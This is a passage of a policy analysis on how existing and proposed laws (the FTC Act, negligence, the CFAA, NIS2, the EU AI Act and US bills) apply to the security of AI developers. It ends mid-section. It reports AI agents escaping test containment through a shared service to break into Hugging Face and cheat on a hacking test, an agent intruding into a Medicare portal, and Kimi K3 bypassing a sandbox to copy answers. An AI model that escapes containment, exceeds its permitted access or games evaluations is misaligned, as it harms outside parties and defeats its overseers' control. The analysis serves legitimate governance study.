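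The advice to start with low-risk tasks also assumes that the reader can decline the risk. An insurance company can keep agents away from its claims database until the technology improves, but a frontier developer testing how well its newest model can hack has already taken on a high-risk task, because the test is meant to measure the danger. The advice is little help to that developer, and the established measures have to be strong enough without it.

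### Can standards bodies keep up?

The EU's AI Act shows how late standards can cause problems for a law. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets into a school, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In October 2025, two months after missing their deadline for the supporting standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Their new goal was the last quarter of 2026, two to five months after the duties were due to begin.

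In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, citing the late standards as a main reason. The Digital Omnibus, the amending act that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies only learned for certain of the delay less than a week before the original deadline.

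Late standards were one cause of the postponement, but some governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and industry had lobbied for more time on other grounds. The law did not strictly need the standards, since following them is voluntary, but without the presumption of conformity they provide, a small firm would have had to guess what "appropriate" security meant. The postponement also delayed the ordinary parts of Article 15, such as resistance to errors and faults, for which engineers had plenty of older guidance.

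The security standard is not yet ready for the new date either. The public enquiry on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards institute (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The drafters then had to address the comments, and the Commission still has to approve the finished text. A companion standard on quality management is further ahead, as its formal vote closed in June (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

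ISO has been slow too. Its experts began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and published it four years later. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the text was in its final stages, attributes the slow pace to the effort needed to align everyone involved and produce something generally acceptable. That effort also gives a standard its authority, since a company is more likely to respect rules that its competitors, customers and government have all accepted.

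Mitch and colleagues see the same tension at NIST. They warn that its deliberate timetable may be too slow for AI, and describe its "zero drafts" pilot, which publishes rough early texts to reach consensus sooner. But a rushed standard may commit to a method before anyone knows whether it is good. For example, a confidential-computing standard written in 2025 would have had to describe large installations that nobody had built.

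ETSI worked much faster, publishing its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European Standard by December. This was possible partly because it asked for little that companies would dispute, and wording such as "proportionate protections" leaves the hard decisions to each company. The documents that attempt the difficult parts, such as the overlay for groups of agents, are late. A legislature could rely on SP 800-53 now for good rules on suppliers, insiders and access, but its rules on poisoned data and prompt injection would have to come from supplements that are new, vague or unfinished.

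On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications, which is why NIST's overlays and profile have new names. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term as covering the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, and calls for proposals on whether to change the statutes. Agencies need not revise older documents, so NIST's draft profile keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title while the page that hosts it uses "SI".

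Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, published on 6 December, reports that some agencies are still using "AI". The new term, "superintelligence", also has another established meaning, a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A court could probably work out what a statute meant by either name. Still, the rebrand is another way AI-specific wording can become outdated, even when the technology hasn't changed. The base catalogue avoided this problem because its title mentions neither term.

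## How far does existing law already reach the security of AI developers?

Several general laws may already oblige AI developers to secure their systems, whether or not the standards bodies finish their AI supplements. The drafters of these laws did not have AI agents in mind, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and policymakers want companies to face consequences when their agents break into other people's systems, but that existing law may offer no clear-cut way to impose them. Five laws come closest to offering one.

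| Law | Who can enforce it | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US) | The Federal Trade Commission | A practice that unfairly injures consumers, or one that deceives them |
| Negligence (mostly US state law) | Anyone who suffered a loss | Carelessness that broke a duty to them and caused the loss |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Federal prosecutors, and victims with large enough losses | Intentional access to a computer without permission |
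| NIS2 Directive (EU) | National authorities | That the developer belongs to a listed sector and took inadequate measures |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | National authorities | An insecure digital product on the EU market |

### Unfair security under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress deliberately left "unfair" open-ended. In 1914, a Senate committee working on the original act considered listing the unfair practices, but concluded that if the law listed twenty, businesses could invent others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes much the same argument about AI today.

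In 1994, Congress added a test for unfairness to section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 2005, the FTC began bringing unfairness cases against companies with poor security. Nearly all of the companies settled, so courts rarely ruled on this use of section 5 until Wyndham, a hotel company, contested its case.

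Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, both the user name and the password for remote access were "micros". Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, Ambro (2015) rejected that argument for a federal appeals court in Philadelphia. A careless company can be liable for foreseeable harm caused by criminals, and because section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices "likely" to injure people, the FTC can act before a breach occurs.

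Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The US Constitution entitles people to fair notice of what the law forbids, but Ambro held that a civil law on business conduct does not have to give much. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. It can judge this with a cost-benefit test, which weighs the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue, and an earlier complaint against another company had described almost the same failings. The court added that, after the second attack, Wyndham certainly knew that it might be breaking the law.

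The court decided only that the case could go ahead. Wyndham settled in December 2015 and agreed to yearly audits against the payment-card industry's security standard, so its general duty became a duty to meet a published standard. The court's reasoning on notice also matters for AI developers. OpenAI's technical report explains in detail how agents escaped through a shared internal service, so a developer that now repeats the mistake would find it hard to claim it had no warning.

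The FTC lost its next big case. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory whose billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer. The program exposed a file with personal information on 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy. The FTC ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

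In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018), writing for the federal appeals court in Atlanta, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security was unfair, but threw out the Commission's order. A company that violated the order could owe up to $41,484 a day, and the court reasoned that nobody should face penalties of that size under an order they cannot understand. An order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been acceptable. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the actual order contained no prohibitions and told LabMD to rebuild its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

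The law firm Debevoise wrote in *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) that most of the FTC's existing security settlements had wording similar to the LabMD order's, and thought the ruling put them in doubt. According to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, the ruling was narrow but would encourage the FTC to micromanage companies' security, which the court had wanted to avoid. That is roughly what happened. In January 2020 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote that its orders had become more specific, naming measures such as access controls, monitoring and encryption.

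The two rulings are compatible. Section 5 can stay general for a century, but an order against a particular company has to be specific enough to obey. If the FTC ordered OpenAI to "maintain reasonable containment" of its tests, the Atlanta court would probably refuse to enforce the order. An order to keep hacking tests off any network with a route to the internet would be clear, but it would bind only OpenAI. It could also become outdated, since such orders commonly last twenty years.

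### The FTC's 2026 investigation

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wants to use existing legal tools against AI developers whose agents do damage. He told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own" (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

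The FTC had opened an investigation that summer. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that the investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, including unauthorised actions during testing, and that the FTC intended to compel senior executives of both companies to testify under oath.

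An unfairness case would need proof of injury to consumers, and the victims of the break-ins were mostly organisations. Hugging Face is a company, although individuals also keep code there. The Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government. Section 5 can cover injuries abroad when the important conduct took place in the United States, but OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records. In the LabMD case, the FTC's administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge because they considered exposing the file harm enough, and the appeals court did not decide whether it was.

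Ferguson has read the injury requirement strictly before. In 2024, when he was still a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the FTC overreaches if it punishes a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The argument about misuse by others would not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because they were running the agents themselves.

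Deception may be easier to prove. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices", and the FTC used the promise against it. In its 2026 subpoenas, the FTC requested marketing materials and privacy policies, which suggests that it is comparing what the developers said with what they did. A developer that advertised carefully isolated tests could face a deception claim if the tests were connected to the internet. Because such claims depend on a company's own statements, they would pose little risk to a developer that said nothing about its tests.

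The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can fine a company that breaks an order against it, or that knowingly breaks an FTC rule defining a particular practice as unfair or deceptive. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026. The News International says the suit concerns ChatGPT's risks to young people's safety and mental health, so even a ruling against OpenAI might do little to clarify how to contain a test.

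### Negligence and the custom of the industry

The Atlanta court traced the FTC's idea of reasonable security to negligence, the law that lets people sue over carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful person would have done, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Negligence law contains no list of technologies that would need updating, and courts have applied it to carriages, cars and computers.

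Courts judge what a careful company would have done partly by what others in its industry do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their owners had not supplied working radios, which would have brought them weather warnings in time to shelter. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though hardly any tug companies supplied radios then. He accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but wrote that it is never the final measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

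By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by showing that Anthropic, Google and Meta had made similar mistakes, because a court could find the whole industry careless, much as Hand did with the tugs.

Published standards are evidence too. A company can show that it was careful by pointing to a respected standard it followed, and a claimant can point to one the company ignored. Neither is conclusive unless a legislature has passed a safe harbour like Ohio's. Evidence can also cover measures that a mandate would omit. For example, a claimant's expert witness could tell a jury about NIST's old control on outgoing attacks, which would not be required even by a law that mandated NIST's strictest baseline.

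Hand later reduced the idea of reasonable care to a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reasoned that a defendant is careless if a precaution costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. With B for the cost of the precaution, P for the reduction in the probability of an accident and L for the size of the loss, the defendant should have taken the precaution if

B < P × L

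Suppose a separate network for hacking tests costs $300,000 a year and an escape would cost outsiders $20 million. If the network cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 3% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $400,000 a year (0.02 × $20 million), and a careful developer would pay for it. With an older, weaker model, the network might cut the chance only from 1% to 0.5%. It would then prevent an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

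The duty in this example became stricter as the models improved, and no legislature had to act, which is a strong argument for general rules. But nobody knows the real probabilities for AI agents, so a jury would have to estimate them after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. The formula gives little practical guidance to a developer planning next month's test.

Victims also face obstacles. Courts in many states are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no existing relationship, and most of what Hugging Face lost was probably staff time and the cost of investigating. Courts are loosening this rule for data breaches. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a hospital system after thieves stole their personal data and used it to file false tax returns. But an employer collects its staff's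 data and can expect to be responsible for it, whereas an AI developer may have no relationship with the company its agent attacks.

Proving causation would be easier than in most security cases. A company that has suffered a data breach can blame the hacker, and the claimant must then show that the crime was foreseeable. When an AI agent commits the break-in, its developer has no independent criminal to blame. The developer may also have records showing what its staff knew. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and similar warnings made Wyndham's third breach hard to excuse.

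Negligence law also develops slowly, because a case sets a precedent only if somebody sues and it reaches a judgment, and companies often settle privately. Victims may prefer not to sue a large technology company that is also one of their customers, as OpenAI was for Hugging Face.

### Computer-intrusion law

If a person had done what the agents did to Hugging Face, they would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Johnson describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether frontier developers could be liable under the Act.

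The difficulty is the word "intentionally". OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack the targets inside ExploitGym, which they had every right to do. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, and the agents went there to cheat on the test. Prosecutors could charge a human tester who broke into another company to cheat on an assignment, but they cannot charge an agent, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's purpose as OpenAI's.

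Ferguson's comments suggest a way around this. He said reviews of the audit trails showed the systems had been carrying out their instructions. This is true if "instructions" means the general task of solving the hacking problems, but much less convincing if it means the particular break-in. The first meaning is enough for consumer law, because section 5 does not require intent. A criminal court would probably require the second. Zweifel-Keegan similarly writes that consumer protection liability extends to what agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not be so broad.

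A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI resumed its tests after a serious warning, but its staff had first investigated and tried to close the holes, which looks more like misjudgement than deliberate ignorance. Under some parts of the Act, recklessness about the damage an intruder causes is enough, but the access itself must still be intentional.

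Victims can bring civil claims under the Act if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they must also prove intentional access. The Act bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer could argue that this covers claims over a badly contained agent.

Congress could add a recklessness offence, but this would widen the Act. The EFF has campaigned for years to narrow it, because prosecutors have used its broad wording against researchers and ordinary users. The new offence could apply to a student whose homemade program accidentally accessed the wrong server as easily as to a company with a thousand agents.

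The Act is nearly as technology-neutral as a computer law can be, but it still depends on an assumption from 1986 that whoever breaks into a computer is a person who meant to. Earlier changes in the means of attack never exposed this assumption because a human always chose the target.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's general cybersecurity laws mainly cover either organisations or products. The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, covers organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, usually with at least 50 staff. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems, including access control, supplier security and incident handling, and must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were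 late.

The lists in NIS2, as adopted, do not name AI developers, but a developer might qualify under another heading. The directive covers cloud computing services, and a company that sells access to its models over the internet may be providing one. It also covers research organisations, defined as those whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development with a view to using the results commercially. A frontier laboratory seems to fit that definition, though one that earns billions from chatbot subscriptions could argue that research is no longer its primary goal.

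If NIS2 covers a developer, it probably covers the developer's internal research too, because the directive applies to the systems that organisations use "for their operations" as well as those that deliver their services. The security measures it requires must also limit the effect of incidents on "other services", which comes closer to protecting a bystander like Hugging Face than most security law does. But the reporting duty covers incidents with a significant impact on the organisation's own services, so it might not cover a quiet intrusion into someone else's server.

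NIS2 also affects developers through their customers. Hospitals and banks must consider the security of their direct suppliers, so they have a reason to demand assurances from an AI company before buying its services. Ludvigsen argues that using language models to build security systems may conflict with the customers' own security duties under EU law, because the models make errors and it is hard to trace how they reached an answer.

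The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. A developer that sells a desktop program containing an AI agent would have to design it securely and fix its flaws for years. The Act does not cover an unreleased research model on the developer's own servers, because the model is not on the market. It also allows companies to supply unfinished software for testing for a limited time, if they label it clearly.

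*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps these overlapping laws for companies that provide agents. It sorts agents into nine categories and finds that the duties depend on what the agent does, in which field, and whose rights it affects. A coding agent, for example, can trigger duties under the Cyber Resilience Act if its code ends up in a covered product. The paper therefore advises companies to start with a complete inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. The inventory would also help a developer planning a test, since it would reveal any shared service with a route to the internet. But the mapping covers agents in use at businesses, because most of the laws begin to apply at that stage.

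### Risky tests before release

Many of these laws leave the same gap around internal testing. The cases against LabMD and Wyndham concerned their customers' data, and the Cyber Resilience Act protects people who buy products. An internal hacking test involves neither customers nor a product on sale, yet one harmed outsiders in 2026. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

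Laws specific to AI can have the same gap. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies with the most capable models should manage risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run, but it is unclear how far this applies to a research model the company never intends to sell. California's SB 53 is an exception, since it requires large developers to say how they manage the risks of using their models internally.

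Other dangerous industries have long had rules on testing. US aviation rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic. This protects bystanders from an aircraft whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it applies whether the aircraft has propellers or jets. Existing law has no equivalent for AI models whose hacking ability has not yet been measured.

One argument against adding new rules for internal tests is that companies run hacking evaluations to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and a burdensome law could lead them to run fewer. Negligence law already covers these tests, the FTC can act against practices that are merely likely to cause injury, and a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to contain its agents. On this view, winning a few cases under the general laws would do more good than amending them.

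That argument depends on victims finding out about the intrusion. US breach-notification laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it may not know about the breach. They generally impose no such duty on the intruder, presumably because legislators did not expect intruders to report themselves. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion about a month before it told the Australian agency. Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's authority to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could also apply to AI developers, but courts would have to accept that this authority covers a company's failure to disclose a breach of someone else's system.

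## Can one law combine lasting duties with rules specific to AI?

A law can apply specifically to AI and still impose a duty that would have made sense in 1995. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already work roughly this way, though they let each company decide what its duty requires. Congress now has several AI security bills before it, and the EFF, RAND and OpenAI have published their own proposals. Nearly all of these bills and proposals single out AI companies or AI systems, but they differ on how much the law should specify, who should revise it, and what should happen to a company that ignores it.

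### Old duties for companies that build AI

The EFF's proposal is the simplest. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want Congress to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". Companies would isolate and log their dangerous tests, and independent investigators would examine incidents. These rules don't depend on how a model works, and a laboratory studying computer viruses in 1995 could have followed them. They are specific to AI only in which companies they cover.

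"Unreasonable" is a term from negligence law, so the duty would be as adaptable and as vague as that law. The isolation and logging requirements give the word some definite meaning. Investigations would clarify it further over time, because published findings put other developers on notice, as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack did, although OpenAI published that report voluntarily.

In an open letter with 499 signatures, a group of scientists including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio has asked for something stricter. They want organisations to keep models with hacking ability off the internet by default, an international body to set containment standards, and a record of containment failures that would later become public (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026, in Greek). An international body would matter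 because Congress has little say over how a company in Beijing runs its tests, and Moonshot AI, which is based there, has had an incident too. Its Kimi K3 model got round a sandbox and copied test answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The letter's trigger depends on what a model can do, which a developer usually learns by running the test. Staying offline by default addresses this problem, because the developer treats every new model as dangerous until it has test results.

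OpenAI's October blueprint asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, services that host models, organisations that offer AI to end users, and the users themselves. Including hosts would close a gap in the state laws, which cover only companies that train models. But the proposal would also move some of the burden from OpenAI to its customers, and "users" could include anyone with a chatbot on their phone.

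OpenAI expects the rules to change often. It wants governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and tighten the rules as models improve. The EFF, by contrast, would see frequent amendment as a sign that Congress had written the wrong law.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern the security of AI developers, and rated each of them.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
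|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements, not measurements, but in all of them, every gain in security places some burden on companies. The researchers would base the choice on how much harm lawmakers expect. If lawmakers think frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, strict federal rules may be worth the burden.

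The mandatory model combines a lasting duty to keep hostile states away from model weights with a trigger based on training computation. In the researchers' example, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are high-risk, those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ are medium-risk, and anything smaller is low-risk. All four models in the earlier table of training figures, including GPT-5, would be medium-risk. Their developers would have to meet baseline controls and undergo yearly audits, but would not have to withstand hostile states or undergo the government's simulated attacks. The low-risk tier has no lower limit, so on its face a student with a very small model would have to register it.

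The numbers are only examples. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would set the real thresholds, and nothing in the plan stops it from lowering them later. A developer that failed an audit would first get deadlines for fixing the problems, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed them, fines could run from $100,000 for late paperwork to $10 million or more for systemic failures, with a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

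The industry consortium could revise its rules without asking Congress, as the payment-card companies do. RAND doubts the consortium could punish violations, because nobody has given such a body legal power over AI developers. It would have to rely on peer pressure and publicising failures, and fear of bad publicity might keep companies from joining.

### What Congress has in front of it

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have since introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act and the American AI Security Act. Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. President Trump had already signed an order on AI security in June. In *AI*, a monthly newsletter on Washington policy, Hecht, Barron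 and Teo (2026) identify it as Executive Order 14409.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Who updates it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training computation, revenue and spending | Publish and follow a safety framework | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Fines, emergency orders |
| American AI Security Act | Release of a "covered" model | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access first | Commerce Department | No release without following NSA advice, unless the review is late |
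| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors that buy or deploy AI agents | Find, identify, monitor and restrict agents | NIST | Federal purchasing rules |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | None that binds | None; NIST writes voluntary standards | NIST, with industry | None |
| Order of June 2026 | A developer's choice to take part | Give the government early access | Federal agencies | None |

#### The FRONTIER Act

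Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations according to what a system can do. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and then classifies companies by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. This covers more start-ups that rely on investors' money. For example, a company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not in California.

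The framework resembles the state version, with two improvements. First, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would then review them at least once a year, so companies would no longer decide alone how much to promise. Second, the definition of a reportable incident is broader. It includes theft of weights and "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but if the models that attacked Hugging Face were large enough to qualify, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that it hadn't lost control of them.

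The bill's list of topics for a framework does not include containing tests, and its cybersecurity item covers only "nonpublic model weights". The Under Secretary's rules must address the listed topics "at a minimum", which leaves room to add containment. But a framework exists to manage catastrophic risks, for which the bill uses the same casualty and damage figures as California, and the Hugging Face attack fell far below them. The Under Secretary could argue that the next escape might be far worse, and a court would then have to decide whether Congress had granted the power to require containment.

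The bill lets the Under Secretary change its thresholds without a new act, but only upwards. Suppose a new technique lets developers build, with 10²⁵ operations, models as dangerous as today's 10²⁶ models. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Following that instruction would mean lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which the bill doesn't allow. Officials could raise the threshold to relieve companies of useless work, which companies would complain about anyway, but could not lower it to cover dangerous models that now fell below it.

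Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Applicants would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Statutes rarely name obsolescence as a ground for action, and a similar clause might have removed some of the payment-card scanners that missed known flaws.

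The verifier decides whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is close to Learned Hand's comparison in the *Carroll Towing* case, and it is general enough that Congress would never need to amend it. However, two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model, and each developer would pick its own verifier.

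The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for other violations. Such orders can be as specific as officials like because they expire before they go out of date. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian article based on a Reuters report, describes another bill that would make the government ask a judge instead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill highlighted ideas the company had proposed earlier in the year. Requiring a judge's approval would provide a check on hasty or political orders but cause some delay.

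The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, but would leave general laws such as negligence in place. The federal threshold would therefore matter more. If models below 10²⁶ operations became dangerous and Congress was slow to act, a state could no longer cover them with its own frontier safety law, and victims would have to rely on the general laws.

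#### Reviews before release

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to examine a covered model before its release, with one possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government in these reviews, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers.

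If the government misses its deadline, the company may release the model. If the NSA can finish six reviews in 60 days and developers submit ten models in the same week, four could be released unreviewed without anyone breaking the law. The rule spares companies the kind of backlog that slowed federal approval of cloud services, but it also lets models skip review when the NSA is short of staff.

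The review also comes too late to contain tests of unreleased models, like the model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face. The bill might even lead to more risky tests, because it would require developers to give the NSA information about their safety testing.

#### Standards from NIST

Two of the bills leave the difficult drafting to NIST. According to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for inventorying the AI agents on a network, verifying who built each one, monitoring them in real time and cutting off their access. Agencies and federal contractors would have to apply these measures when they buy and use agents. NIST and CISA would also add the measures to existing guidance, as the EFF would probably prefer.

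The bill's duty applies to AI agents, but a security manager would recognise it as an inventory with access control. Its weakness is that it relies on agents identifying themselves, which intruders have no reason to do, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems as intruders. The bill would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where an up-to-date record of what each agent could reach might have exposed the shared service with a route out. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and stand to gain from such standards.

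The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST and industry define "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract a model's abilities by studying its answers, and write voluntary standards for stopping them. Congress would name the technique but leave its definition to NIST, so the definition could change without a new act. The deadlines are drafted less carefully. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that NIST must publish these standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no date for establishing them, so NIST could delay indefinitely without missing the deadline.

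#### The voluntary order

Under the June order, a developer may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details of the testing framework, though its columnist suspects there is little to hide yet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests are keeping up with the models. The order could also be revoked in a day, as President Biden's AI order was in January 2025.

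None of the bills has become law. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, when all unfinished bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress.

### Duties that follow what an agent may do

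A law could focus on what an operator lets a model do rather than on measurements of the model. The Common Dreams article on regulating agents proposed this as an alternative to thresholds, and the scientists' letter partly takes this approach. InfoCom reports that, for models that stay connected, the signatories want developers to weigh the actions they permit against their limited ability to predict whether a model's behaviour will cause a security failure.

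A statute built on this idea might look like the invented scheme below. Each row includes the duties of the rows above it.

| What the agent can do | What its operator must do |
|---|---|
| Read files that the operator supplies | Apply ordinary security |
| Run code on an isolated machine | Check that the machine has no route out, and keep logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Use the internet or log in to other services | Limit which sites it can reach, and keep someone on duty who can stop it |
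| Attack software with its usual safeguards removed | Have an outside expert check the containment before the test |

The rules in this scheme do not depend on model size, so cheaper training would not affect them. A small model with the password to a hospital's database would face stricter rules than a very large one that summarises documents, which seems right.

The difficulty is that agents can sometimes do things they aren't permitted to do. OpenAI never permitted its agents to use the internet during ExploitGym, but they found a way through a shared service. Even an honest company would have overlooked that connection if it classified its agents by the permissions it had granted. The scheme would easily have caught the Medicare agent, which had internet access as part of its job.

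So the law would have to be based on what an agent can reach in practice, including shared services and any other agents it can talk to. That is hard to establish, and OpenAI got it wrong in July. Still, an inspector can trace a network connection and test whether it is open, whereas nobody can tell from the number of operations used to train a model whether it will break into something.

### One duty in three drafts

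The trade-offs are easier to see in statutory language. Each of these invented drafts tries to make companies contain dangerous tests.

The checklist draft is specific to AI and prescriptive:

> A developer of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may test the model's hacking ability only on machines with no internet connection. The developer must use separate credentials for each test and scan the model's written reasoning for attempts to escape.

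The standards draft is technology-neutral and relies on NIST:

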